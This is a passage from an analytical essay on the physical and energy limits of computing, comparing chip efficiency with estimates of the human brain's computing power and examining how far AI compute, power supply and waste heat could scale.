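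Progress could slow well before then. The industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues used projected that by 2037 transistor spacing would shrink from 48 to 38 nanometers and voltage would fall to 0.6 volts, with no change in wire capacitance. Those changes would cut the wire energy per switch by a factor of only 1.7, while doubling efficiency every 2.7 years from 2022 to 2037 would mean a 47-fold improvement. Most of that improvement would have to come from using fewer transistors per operation and moving data less. More specialized chips can do both, but they are useful for fewer tasks.

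### Hardware outside the estimate

The CMOS estimate does not cover reversible chips or chips that calculate inside their memory, represent numbers with continuous signals, or use light.

In-memory computing avoids fetching the weights. Purdue University's *Rethinking AI hardware to meet growing energy demands* (2026) describes a plan by Kaushik Roy and his colleagues for such hardware. In one common design, each memory cell stores a weight as an electrical conductance. A voltage across the cell drives a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet on a shared wire add together, so the memory multiplies and sums without moving any weights. The savings could be very large for a model serving one user, where fetching weights takes 180 times as much energy as arithmetic, but for the large matrix multiplication on the B200, eliminating all data movement would improve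 efficiency by a factor of only 1.2.

Neural networks can also tolerate occasional errors, so their hardware could switch with less than the 100 kT that reliable logic needs. The thermodynamic computers described earlier even use thermal noise to do the calculation. But wires use up to half the energy in a digital chip. In a chip where they use half, cutting only the transistors' energy tenfold would reduce the total by less than half.

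Analog hardware, which represents numbers by continuous quantities such as voltage or brightness, has much lower theoretical limits. Tkachenko (2025), in *Thermodynamic bounds on energy use in Deep Neural Networks*, points out that most of a network's work consists of multiplying signals by weights and adding them. Light scattering through a suitably patterned material can do this without any minimum loss of energy. Only the artificial neurons have to erase information, because each one switches on or off and must return to off before the next input. If ν neurons include an average of νₐ active ones, and νₐ is a small share of the total, the minimum energy is

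E = kT νₐ (1 + ln(ν/νₐ)).

For a million neurons with 1% active, that is about 2.3 × 10^-16 joules per pass through the network, however many weights connect them.

Tkachenko also describes an analog network with no lower limit on the energy it wastes. It behaves as if a spring pulled each neuron toward the value that its inputs require. When the inputs change slowly, the system stays close to its lowest energy and wastes almost none. It has only one stable state for each input, so it avoids the merging of two stable states that erasing a digital bit requires. It is slow, however, because the inputs have to change slowly compared with the time the neurons take to settle.

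For a language model with 65 billion weights, Tkachenko compares the roughly 4 joules per token that existing chips use with a digital Landauer limit of 5 × 10^-8 joules and an analog limit of 10^-14 joules. Counting two 16-bit operations per weight gives a lower digital limit, about 6 × 10^-9 joules. The analog limit leaves out the energy needed to generate light, convert signals between analog and digital form, and keep noise low enough for accurate answers. Practical optical or analog machines could therefore use far more energy than this limit and still use less than today's chips.

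Analog hardware has a smaller advantage in training. An analog network learns as its weights drift toward values that fit the examples, and thermal noise must not drown out what it learns from them. For N weights and D training examples, Tkachenko derives a minimum energy of about 2NDkT. Digital training takes about 6ND operations, which at 16 bits each gives a Landauer limit of roughly 67NDkT, about 30 times the analog limit. But many recent models use only a small share of their weights for each token, and digital hardware can skip the rest. For such models, digital training could in principle use less energy than analog.

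A network stored as the physical state of an analog device is also much harder to copy than a digital model, and each copy might need adjusting or retraining because devices differ slightly. AI systems on the most energy-efficient hardware might therefore lose one of their main advantages over people, which is that they are easy to copy.

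## How efficient the human brain is as a computer

Chip makers publish the speed and power consumption of their products, so anyone can calculate a chip's efficiency. The brain's efficiency is less certain because only its power consumption is well known. Estimates of how much computing it does on 20 watts differ by many orders of magnitude, and people who accept similar estimates still disagree about how much more efficient a machine could be.

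### Where the 20 watts go

The brain runs on ATP, a molecule that cells make using glucose and oxygen. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), about 400 miles of capillaries bring both to brain cells. An infant's brain uses close to half of the body's energy, compared with a fifth in an adult.

Neurons use much of their ATP to pump ions. A resting neuron keeps most sodium ions outside its membrane and most potassium ions inside. During a spike, sodium rushes in and potassium rushes out. A protein in the membrane then restores the difference, using one ATP molecule for every three sodium ions it pushes out and two potassium ions it brings back. In 2001, the neuroscientists David Attwell and Simon Laughlin worked out an energy budget for these processes, which *Your brain runs on a light bulb* gives in round numbers. One spike uses hundreds of millions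 of ATP molecules in the neuron that fires and even more in the cells that receive it. Each receiving synapse has to pump its own ions and recycle its chemical messenger.

In a living cell, one ATP molecule supplies roughly 8 × 10^-20 joules, about 27 times the Landauer bound. If a spike uses 400 million ATP molecules, it takes 3 × 10^-11 joules, or 10 billion times the bound. If that energy is divided among 5,000 receiving synapses, each synapse's share is two million times the bound.

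Most of this energy goes to moving information. *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020) separates the energy the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses to compute from the energy it uses to communicate. Their follow-up, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (2021), counts spikes and the release of chemical messengers as communication. By this count, computation uses about 1% of the brain's 20 watts.

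Chips, too, can use far more energy to fetch numbers than to do arithmetic with them. Communication and computation are harder to separate in a brain, because a synapse delivers a signal and weights it in a single event. A fair comparison of brains and chips therefore uses the total power of each.

### Four ways to estimate the brain's computing power

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) summarizes four ways to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to do everything the brain does.

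Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method, in which he counts the brain's signals and estimates how much arithmetic a computer would need to imitate each one. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and its neurons fire an average of 0.1 to 1 times a second, so it has 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events (spikes arriving at a synapse) a second. In the simplest model, each event takes about one FLOP, to add the synapse's weight to the next cell's voltage. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP in case the real process is more complicated, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each neuron to decide whether to fire, which gives the same range for 10^11 neurons.

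The brain also learns, and its cells influence each other through slower chemical signals and electric fields. Carlsmith thinks these processes matter but would probably not add much to the total, because most of them are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes.

The mechanistic range could be too low. One group trained an artificial network to reproduce the responses of a single neuron in detail, and imitating the whole brain that way might take 10^21 FLOP/s. The range could also be too high, since neurons are noisy, many have overlapping functions, and evolution could never redesign the brain from scratch. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower figure stronger, but warns that the experts he interviewed may have been more sympathetic to low figures than the field as a whole.

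The functional method takes the computing power needed to imitate a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, and scales it up to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that detecting edges and motion as the retina does takes 10^9 calculations per second. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy, so it would need 10^12 to 10^15 calculations per second. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and signalling that something expected is missing. Newer networks that predict the retina's output need around 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which scales up to between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

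Carlsmith made a similar calculation for the visual cortex. EfficientNet-B2, a program that classifies images, uses 10^9 FLOP per image. People can recognize about ten images a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. His middle case assumes that fully human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10^12 FLOP/s. It also assumes that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex, which is 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain. Dividing 10^12 by that share gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith calls his assumptions "very made-up," and other assumptions give estimates from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

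The communication method compares how much information brains and computers move. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, loosely estimated that the brain moves no more information than a V100, an NVIDIA accelerator that performs 10^14 FLOP/s. AI Impacts, a research group, instead compared synaptic events with a benchmark that measures how quickly supercomputers can follow links in a random network. It estimated the brain's speed at 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 links per second. Supercomputers perform 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they follow per second, so a computer that matched the brain on this benchmark would perform 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith did not check either estimate in detail.

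The limit method divides the brain's power, 20 watts, by the Landauer bound, which is 2.97 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased at body temperature. The result is about 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second. An ideal computer that erased one bit per operation could therefore perform about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s on the brain's power. It could perform about 10^21 FLOP/s if it erased eight bits per operation, and about 10^19 if it used existing designs for multiplying numbers, which erase hundreds of bits per operation.

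| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Synaptic events and firing decisions | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional, retina | Moravec's estimate | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional, retina | Networks that predict the retina's output | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional, visual cortex | An image classifier | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Communication | Comparison with a V100 | 10^14 or less |
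| Communication | Links followed per second | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | 20 watts and the Landauer bound | At most 7 × 10^21 |

The last figure is an upper limit only if the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP that a computer would need to imitate it. Physics does not require this, since a system can in principle compute reversibly, without erasing bits. Several experts still told Carlsmith they were confident that the real requirement is far lower. He thought their best arguments were about how much energy living tissue is likely to waste, and those arguments hardly depend on Landauer's principle.

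### What the central estimate means

Carlsmith's central estimate is that 10^15 FLOP/s would probably be enough to match the human brain, given the right software. He thinks there is less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10^21 FLOP/s. He compares the method to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough but not whether a better design would need fewer.

The estimate also covers only running a finished system, and training one takes far more computation. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses 10^10 FLOP per image but took 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

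In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argues that such estimates are useless for predicting when AI will match people. He points out that nobody would conclude from the brain's 20 watts that a human-level AI must also use 20 watts. AI may differ from the brain just as much in how it uses computation, so he sees no reason to expect the two to need the same amount of it. This is a good objection to forecasts that predict the date of human-level AI by asking when computers will reach 10^15 FLOP/s. It is a weaker objection to Carlsmith's own claim, which is only that some program could do the brain's work at that speed.

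### The brain compared with a chip

At 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, the brain performs the equivalent of 5 × 10^13 FLOP/J. NVIDIA's Rubin accelerator, at 1,800 watts, performs 2.2 × 10^12 FLOP/J with 16-bit numbers and 1.9 × 10^13 with 4-bit numbers.

| Brain's assumed FLOP/s | Brain's FLOP/J | Brain against Rubin, 16-bit | Brain against Rubin, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 5 × 10^11 | 4.4 times worse | 39 times worse |
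| 10^15 | 5 × 10^13 | 23 times better | 2.6 times better |
| 10^17 | 5 × 10^15 | 2,300 times better | 260 times better |

The 4-bit comparison is probably closer to how synapses work, since most estimates put their precision at about five bits or less. On the central estimate, the best chips are already within a factor of three of the brain's energy efficiency. Including the power used by the rest of the data center widens the gap to a factor of between 3.6 and 6. But the brain also depends on a body, which uses about 100 watts in total. At 10^15 FLOP/s, that works out to 10^13 FLOP/J, roughly the same as a data center full of Rubin chips.

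The brain is much further from the Landauer bound. Its power use of 20 watts, divided among 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second, is 2 × 10^-14 to 2 × 10^-12 joules per event, or 7 million to 700 million times the bound of kT ln 2. Some of that energy keeps cells alive and would be needed even if no signals arrived.

### The dispute over how much room is left

People argued at length online about how much of this gap a machine could close. Yudkowsky had written in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. He contrasted it with ATP synthase, an enzyme that makes ATP. The enzyme is more than 1.5 billion years old and may be close to 100% efficient. Brains are much newer, and they have to pump thousands of ions in and out of every stretch of nerve fiber before it can fire again. His figure matches the low end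 of the range above if each synaptic event does the work of about 13 bit erasures.

Jacob Cannell, a programmer who has worked on graphics and machine learning, estimated in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the physical limit on efficiency. Cannell explained that the brain's distance from the limit affects how far AI could surpass it. If hardware can improve a millionfold beyond the brain, an AI that reached human level could far surpass it on better chips. If the brain is already near the limit, matching it would use up most of the possible improvement.

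Cannell's case starts with the energy a reliable bit needs, which he takes to be roughly 1 electronvolt. A bit that uses only kT ln 2 of energy flips by chance almost half the time. With 0.1 electronvolts, about 5.6 times kT ln 2 at room temperature, the error rate falls to about 1%.

He then applied this energy per bit to wiring by treating a wire as a row of tiles, each about a nanometer long, and assuming that a signal uses that energy at every tile. That comes to about 10^-19 joules per bit per nanometer. His figures imply that the brain has around a billion meters of axons and other nerve fibers, carrying an average of 10 bits per second, so the wiring would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

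Synapses add a similar amount. Cannell treated each one as an analog multiplier whose signal is the number of charged particles that cross a membrane. Random variation in that number grows with its square root, so each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many particles. Eight bits of precision take around 100,000 particles, which use 6,000 electronvolts, or 10^-15 joules. At 10^14 to 10^15 events per second, that is another 0.1 to 1 watt. The total of 0.2 to 2 watts is 2% to 20% of the 10 watts he assumed for the brain.

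DaemonicSigil (2023), in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by a pseudonymous writer, rejected each step:

- A machine can recover most of the energy that holds a reliable bit in place, so only kT ln 2 has to turn into heat.
- Nothing requires the multiplication to be analog. A digital machine could multiply two 8-bit numbers for less than 0.32 electronvolts, the minimum for erasing the 16 input bits, which is almost 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure.
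- Moving a bit has no minimum energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance for free.

All three points are correct as physics, and the feedback-trap experiment by Jun and colleagues supports the point about reliable bits. But a multiplication could use as little as 0.32 electronvolts only on a reversible machine, because an ordinary multiplier also erases bits at every gate. The existing designs in Carlsmith's calculation erase about 700 bits per operation, which takes 700 electronvolts at 1 electronvolt per bit. That is only about nine times less than the figure for Cannell's analog synapse, and it doesn't include the energy used in the wires.

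Cannell replied that he meant only conventional, irreversible machines, which throw away the full energy of each bit, as brains and present chips do. He agreed that he should have said so more consistently. He doubts that reversible computers will ever be practical at room temperature. He also argued that Yudkowsky must have had conventional machines in mind too, since pumping ions would be irrelevant to a comparison with exotic ones.

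Yudkowsky found even this narrower claim hard to believe. In the comments on *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), he asked how a synapse that releases about 10,000 messenger molecules for each spike, and then pumps them all back, could be near the limit. Cannell replied that a synapse does much more than pass on a single bit, because it also stores a weight, adjusts it through learning, multiplies the incoming signal by it and boosts the result. He added that the large number of particles reduces noise.

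By Cannell's own reasoning, the brain's efficiency depends on how precise its synapses are. A synapse with 4.7 bits of precision, or 26 distinguishable strengths, needs only about 700 particles (26²). A synapse that used 100,000 would be using over 100 times more than it needs. Cannell acknowledged that most synapses are less precise than eight bits, but he argued that the most precise ones use most of the energy.

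The readers' contest announced in that thread drew more than 100 comments, and its results undermined the wiring estimate in particular. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), Steven Byrnes, one of four winners, objected to treating a wire as a row of separate bits. When the voltage at one end of a short wire rises smoothly, the voltage along the whole wire rises with it, so no information is copied or erased along the way. Another winner calculated the losses in a real 100-meter coaxial cable, which can carry about 160 billion bits per second and turns 0.906 watts of a 1-watt signal into heat. That is less than 0.06 femtojoules (6 × 10^-17 joules) per bit per millimeter, whereas Cannell had given 10 femtojoules as the minimum for a conventional wire. The organizer, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, concluded that the tile model was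 probably invalid.

A coaxial cable is far too thick to connect transistors or neurons, and Cannell's numbers match real chips well. Chip wiring at 0.7 volts uses about 100 femtojoules per millimeter, which is his figure for a wire at 1 volt. He accurately described what engineers achieve today, but he was wrong to call it a thermodynamic limit.

In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, Cannell (2023) also argued from the state of the chip industry that if the brain were six orders of magnitude from the limit, chips should have overtaken it long before miniaturization ran out. But miniaturization is running into the limits of present transistors, which lie far above the Landauer bound.

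Ho and colleagues' estimate of those limits is a better answer to Cannell's question. Their central estimate is that the best conventional chip would perform 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, which is 94 times the brain's efficiency if the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s. If the brain does 10^17, the two are about equally efficient, and if it does 10^13, the chip would be 9,400 times as efficient. So Yudkowsky's claim holds for what physics allows, but for machines that engineers know how to build, the possible improvement on the brain's efficiency is more likely to be around two orders of magnitude than six.

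### Running a brain a thousand times faster

Energy may also explain why the brain is slow. Neurons work at about 0.07 volts, and Cannell calculated that transistors at such low voltages could switch millions of times a second, while neurons can signal at most about a thousand times a second. But each signal uses a certain amount of energy, so a brain that sent a thousand times as many signals per second would need a thousand times the power. Using Cannell's figure of 10 watts for the brain, that would be 10 kilowatts, and a brain a million times faster would need 10 megawatts.

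A person could not survive with a brain that used 10 kilowatts. The brain would warm by about two degrees every second, and the person would need to eat around 200,000 kilocalories a day, enough food for 100 people.

For a machine, 10 kilowatts is a modest amount of power. A one-liter sphere giving off that much heat would produce about 200,000 watts per square meter of surface, roughly a sixth of the heat per square meter from the processor dies in a Rubin chip. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost 80 cents an hour, and in that hour the machine would do as much thinking as a person does in a thousand hours. One commenter in the prize thread pointed out that even a machine that used a thousand times the brain's power and thought no faster than a person would cost less per hour to run than the minimum wage. Others noted that an AI's owner can make it larger, up to the size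 of a factory, so it could outperform people without being more efficient.

Cannell accepted that electricity is not the main obstacle to the first such machines, but argued that it limits their number. The world generates less than 5 terawatts, enough for at most 250 million machines using 20 kilowatts each. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) goes much further, arguing that an AI far beyond human ability would need more energy than civilization can supply. It cites Frontier, then the fastest supercomputer, which performed 1.685 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 21 megawatts. At Frontier's efficiency, Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 12 kilowatts, and on Rubin chips with 16-bit numbers it would take about 450 watts. The paper's conclusion therefore depends on a mind needing far more computation than Carlsmith estimated.

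Extra power does not automatically make an AI think faster, however. Cannell estimated that about 1,000 of the GPUs available in 2021 would be needed just to store a network with as many weights as the brain has synapses. At the H100's 11.68 picojoules per bit, fetching 10^15 bits from memory takes almost 12 kilojoules, so reading them all 100 times a second would take 1.2 megawatts. If 1,000 copies of the network run side by side, they can share each reading, and the power for each copy falls to 1.2 kilowatts. The same hardware is therefore much better at running 1,000 minds at human speed than one mind at 1,000 times human speed. The 1,000 minds would do just as well on work that can be divided among them, but they would finish a long chain of reasoning no sooner than a single mind at human speed. To speed up such reasoning without using so much power, engineers would have to keep the weights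 where the arithmetic happens, as the brain does.

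## How much further AI computing can grow

A company can give an AI system more chips, which nobody can do for a brain. In March 2025 Forethought published what it called a rough estimate of how far this growth could go. It measured growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently software uses it. Computing power is in turn the power supply multiplied by the operations each joule buys, so

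effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP/J × watts.

Forethought estimated that software could still improve by about 12 orders of magnitude, chips by 6 and the power supply on Earth by 5. These factors multiply, so their orders of magnitude add up to about 23 in total.

### Software

The software figure starts from a comparison between educating a person and training a model. Forethought put a human lifetime of learning at 10^24 FLOP, about what a brain would perform in 30 years at Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s. It expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to need 10^29 FLOP to train, assuming that GPT-6 would exceed GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had exceeded GPT-2. If GPT-6 then got as much out of each operation as a person does, it would still have needed 10^5 times as many operations to learn.

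Forethought added another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, based on an estimate by Davidson and Houlden, because the brain is not the best possible learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study and could learn more from better teaching material, and the brain evolved by blind search under biological constraints. This brought the total to 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

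OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's figures, puts its training at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly a hundredth of what Forethought guessed. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so training compute grew about 47-fold over two generations, rather than the 5,000-fold that Forethought's guess implies. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each GPT model before GPT-5 was about 100 times larger than the last, and GPT-5 broke the pattern. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI did not want to spend the extra time and computing while under pressure from competitors.

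With the real figure, the gap between GPT-6 and a human lifetime is three orders of magnitude instead of five, and the midpoint for software falls from 12 to 10. The uncertainty about the brain matters even more. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s puts a lifetime of learning at 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP, so the gap could be anywhere from one to five orders of magnitude. Adding Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 10 gives a range for software of 5 to 15 orders of magnitude.

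These figures also cover only the final training run. Ostrovsky (2026) reports in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that final runs made up less than a quarter of research computing at three AI companies, with the rest going to experiments and abandoned models. Forethought's figure for people likewise leaves out the human equivalent, the evolution that gave a baby's brain its structure.

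Even a gain of ten orders of magnitude is hard to take literally. It would mean training a system as good as GPT-6 Astra with 9.4 × 10^16 FLOP, which one Rubin chip could perform in 24 seconds. Training usually takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, so a model with a billion weights could be trained on only 16 million tokens, or about 120 books. No method could extract from 120 books all the facts that a leading model learns from a large share of the internet. The gain could still be real if it meant that better software could produce a far more capable system with the computing that trained Astra. But nobody can test that, because it would require comparing the new system with one trained by existing software in a run 10^10 times larger than any so far.

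### Chips

For chips of the present kind, Forethought used Ho and colleagues' estimate that energy efficiency could improve 200-fold, about 2 orders of magnitude. Its figure of 6 orders of magnitude assumes that engineers reach the Landauer bound of about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it erases 8 bits. Forethought rounded this up to 10 to cover the intermediate steps, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J, 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 10^13 FLOP/J that chips achieve today.

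The allowance of two bits for intermediate steps is too small for ordinary logic. Existing multiplier designs erase about 700 bits per operation, which lowers the limit to 5 × 10^17 FLOP/J, or 4.7 orders of magnitude above today's chips. Reaching the full 6.5 orders of magnitude would require largely reversible circuits.

### Power

Forethought estimated that AI uses 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity and assumed that this share could grow a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30%. It also estimated that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy people capture by 3,000. Together, these increases would multiply the energy available for AI by 300,000, which Forethought rounded down to 5 orders of magnitude.

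AI has already used up some of the first factor. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the capacity of all AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts in late 2025. Running constantly at full power, they would use 0.9% of the world's electricity, which averages about 3.5 terawatts. A 30% share would be only 35 times more.

The factor of 3,000 is the weaker assumption. Multiplying today's electricity generation by 3,000 gives about 10^16 watts. Sunlight at the ground averages roughly 200 watts per square meter, so panels that convert 20% of it yield 40 watts per square meter. Generating 10^16 watts would take 260 trillion square meters of panels, about 1.75 times the Earth's land area. Panels on a tenth of the land would produce 6 × 10^14 watts. If AI received 30% of that, it would have 6,000 times its present power, or nearly 4 orders of magnitude more.

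Forethought added 9 orders of magnitude for capturing all of the Sun's output, which is 3.8 × 10^26 watts. The arithmetic is sound, since collectors around the whole Sun, with the same 20% efficiency and the same 30% share for AI, would supply about 15 orders of magnitude more power than AI has now. But at the Earth's distance they would form a shell 300 million kilometers across. The shell could house a vast number of separate minds, but a single mind spread across it could hardly be fast, because light takes 17 minutes to cross that distance.

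| Factor | Forethought's estimate (orders of magnitude) | Estimate after the corrections above |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 10, with a range of 5 to 15 |
| Chips, present technology | 2 | 2 |
| Chips, Landauer bound | 6 | 5 with ordinary logic |
| Power from sunlight on Earth | 5 | 4 |
| Power from the whole Sun | 14 | 15 |

With present chip technology and power from Earth, the corrected figures add up to 16 orders of magnitude of growth. Most of that comes from software, and that part is speculative. Chips and power account for 6 orders of magnitude, so computing could grow a millionfold even if software never improved again.

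### The power supply in 2026

For now, the time needed to build and connect infrastructure limits AI computing far more than the supply of sunlight does. Ostrovsky puts AI at a few percent of US electricity use, compared with 12% for air conditioning, and reports that the power data centers need has roughly doubled every year. More efficient computing has not reduced total electricity use. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, points out that demand can grow faster than the energy per task falls, particularly now that software agents make many model calls for each user request.

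In November 2026 Epoch AI named SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee the largest AI data center. Epoch had projected that the site would have the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips in July 2026. The largest site in August 2024 had the equivalent of 80,000. One H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which is Carlsmith's central estimate for one human brain, so Colossus 2 at its projected capacity would match about a million brains. Meta's Hyperion site should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028.

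Connections to the electricity grid have been the main bottleneck, and many companies get around it by burning natural gas on site. Ostrovsky gives the example of xAI, which brought a 140-megawatt data center online in 122 days. The US grid could also have 76 gigawatts of spare capacity for data centers if they partly shut down at peak times, cutting their annual consumption by 0.25%, although the technical problems are considerable.

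On current trends, US AI data centers could need 100 gigawatts by 2030, nearly as much as the 120 gigawatts that all of US industry used on average in 2025. Epoch AI expects the largest single training runs to draw 4 to 16 gigawatts by then. The largest US power plant generates about 7 gigawatts, so developers might have to spread one training run over several sites. In an older forecast, Epoch AI calculated that a campus of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support training runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP. The 10^29 FLOP that Forethought expected for GPT-6 may therefore be possible around 2030.

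### Data centers in orbit

Some companies want to avoid the grid by putting data centers in space. In a suitable orbit the Sun shines almost all the time, and a solar panel receives about seven times as much sunlight as one on the ground. Cooling is harder because a vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) notes that orbiting clusters would need radiators covering several square kilometers.

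The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the area. A surface of area A at temperature T radiates

P = εσAT⁴,

where σ is 5.67 × 10^-8 watts per square meter per kelvin to the fourth power, and ε, the emissivity, is about 0.9 for a good radiator. At 45°C, or 318 kelvins, each square meter gives off 522 watts. A flat panel radiates from both faces, so it sheds 1,044 watts per square meter. A one-gigawatt data center would need 0.96 square kilometers of such panels, turned edge-on to the Sun so that they absorb little sunlight. At 80°C it would need only 0.63, but the chips would have to run hotter.

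The solar panels would be larger than the radiators. Sunlight in orbit delivers 1,361 watts per square meter, so panels with 25% efficiency would need to cover 2.9 square kilometers to supply one gigawatt. Radiators make the project bigger but do not rule it out. Launch costs and the difficulty of replacing failed chips are probably greater obstacles.

Zhu and Zhu also warn about the heat from the launches. Suppose a one-gigawatt site weighs 20,000 tonnes and each rocket lifts 100 tonnes while burning 1,000 tonnes of methane. The 200 launches would release about 10^16 joules, as much as the data center would give off in four months. A site that lasted several years would therefore keep much more heat off Earth than its launches added.

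### Waste heat and the planet

Zhu and Zhu's main reason for moving computing off the Earth is that nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat. If computing keeps growing exponentially, they expect the planet's limited ability to shed heat to become AI's main bottleneck within decades.

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and radiates nearly the same amount back into space. People use energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts, or one six-thousandth of the absorbed sunlight. Spread over the Earth's surface, that is 0.04 watts per square meter. The greenhouse gases that people have added to the air trap about 3 watts per square meter, so the heat released by energy use is a minor cause of warming today.

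The Stefan-Boltzmann law also shows when it would matter. Radiated power grows with the fourth power of temperature, so for small changes

ΔT ≈ (T/4) × (ΔP/P).

The Earth radiates heat as if its temperature were 255 kelvins. An extra 1% of heat, or 1.2 × 10^15 watts, would therefore warm it by about 0.6 degrees, and feedbacks such as additional water vapor in the air could double or triple that warming. The added heat would be 60 times all present human energy use and 40,000 times the power capacity of AI data centers.

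If AI's power use doubled every year, it would grow 40,000-fold in just over 15 years, so Zhu and Zhu's timing is possible in principle. But after only seven doublings, AI would need more electricity than the world generates today. The difficulty of building enough power plants would probably slow the growth long before the planet's temperature did.

How much a given amount of electricity heats the planet depends on its source. Fossil and nuclear fuels release heat that would otherwise have stayed locked up. Solar panels can also add heat, because they absorb sunlight that the ground would have reflected. Zhu and Zhu don't count this heat when they regard solar and wind power as safe on the grounds that both only redirect energy the Sun has already delivered. Desert sand reflects around 35% of sunlight and a solar panel perhaps 10%. Under an average of 200 watts of sunlight per square meter,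 the panel absorbs 50 watts more than the sand did and generates 40 watts of electricity. Solar panels on bright desert can therefore heat the planet by slightly more than the power they produce. A nuclear plant releases more heat, about three joules for each joule of electricity, while panels over dark ground or water add hardly any.

Zhu and Zhu hope that AI will offset the heat it produces by cutting waste elsewhere. In freight shipping, for example, computing better routes uses a tiny fraction of the energy it saves in fuel. They accept that people may use the savings for further growth, as has often happened when a resource became cheaper to use.

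### Would superintelligence need too much energy?

The claim in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* that civilization could not power a superintelligence applies only to present kinds of chip. Klaus Stiefel and Jay Coggan, who wrote the paper, base it on the equation

E = E_brain × f × G × s.

E_brain is the power of one brain, which the paper puts at 12 watts, and f is how many times more energy a computer needs to do the same thinking. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the AI has to match, and s is the factor by which it must surpass them. The paper sets s at 3 because a human brain is three times the size of a chimpanzee's.

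The result depends on f, which they took from the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate a mouse brain in molecular and cellular detail. Simulating one second of activity in 10 million neurons took 270 kilowatts for more than eight hours. A human brain has 10,000 times as many neurons, so simulating one at the same speed would take 2.7 gigawatts. They calculated that this is 9 × 10^8 times the brain's power, although dividing by the brain's 12 watts gives 2.25 × 10^8. They then multiplied their figure by 30,000, because the simulation ran that many times slower than real time, to get an f of 2.7 × 10^13.

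If G is 8 billion people, the equation gives 7.8 × 10^24 watts, about 2% of the Sun's output. Surpassing a single person would take 9.7 × 10^14 watts, about 800 times the generating capacity of the United States.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. In a preprint, *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, the same researchers counted only 8 million brains, reasoning that about 1% of people plan and coordinate human activity and spend a tenth of their time on it. They also used an f ten times larger than in the published version, and their main estimate was 100 times lower.

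A more serious problem is that f measures the resources needed to simulate living cells, and a machine needs those resources only if intelligence depends on the details of those cells. Stiefel and Coggan anticipated this objection. They accepted that a machine need not copy the brain's structure, but insisted that it must do the same amount of computation, and they rejected clever programming as a shortcut. They also did not count success in limited domains as evidence of human-level intelligence.

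AI systems have since achieved a great deal without detailed simulations of neurons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and the model helped solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for years. The model also uses ordinary computer programs to do professional work. These results do not cover physical work such as building a footpath, Stiefel and Coggan's example of a task beyond AI, but they extend far beyond one limited domain.

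The energy figures are even harder to reconcile with the argument. One second of human thought would take a computer 7.7 × 10^13 joules, or 21 gigawatt-hours, by the paper's own calculation. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, Ritchie estimates that an AI agent uses between several and tens of watt-hours for an entire task, while a brain uses 20 watt-hours in an hour.

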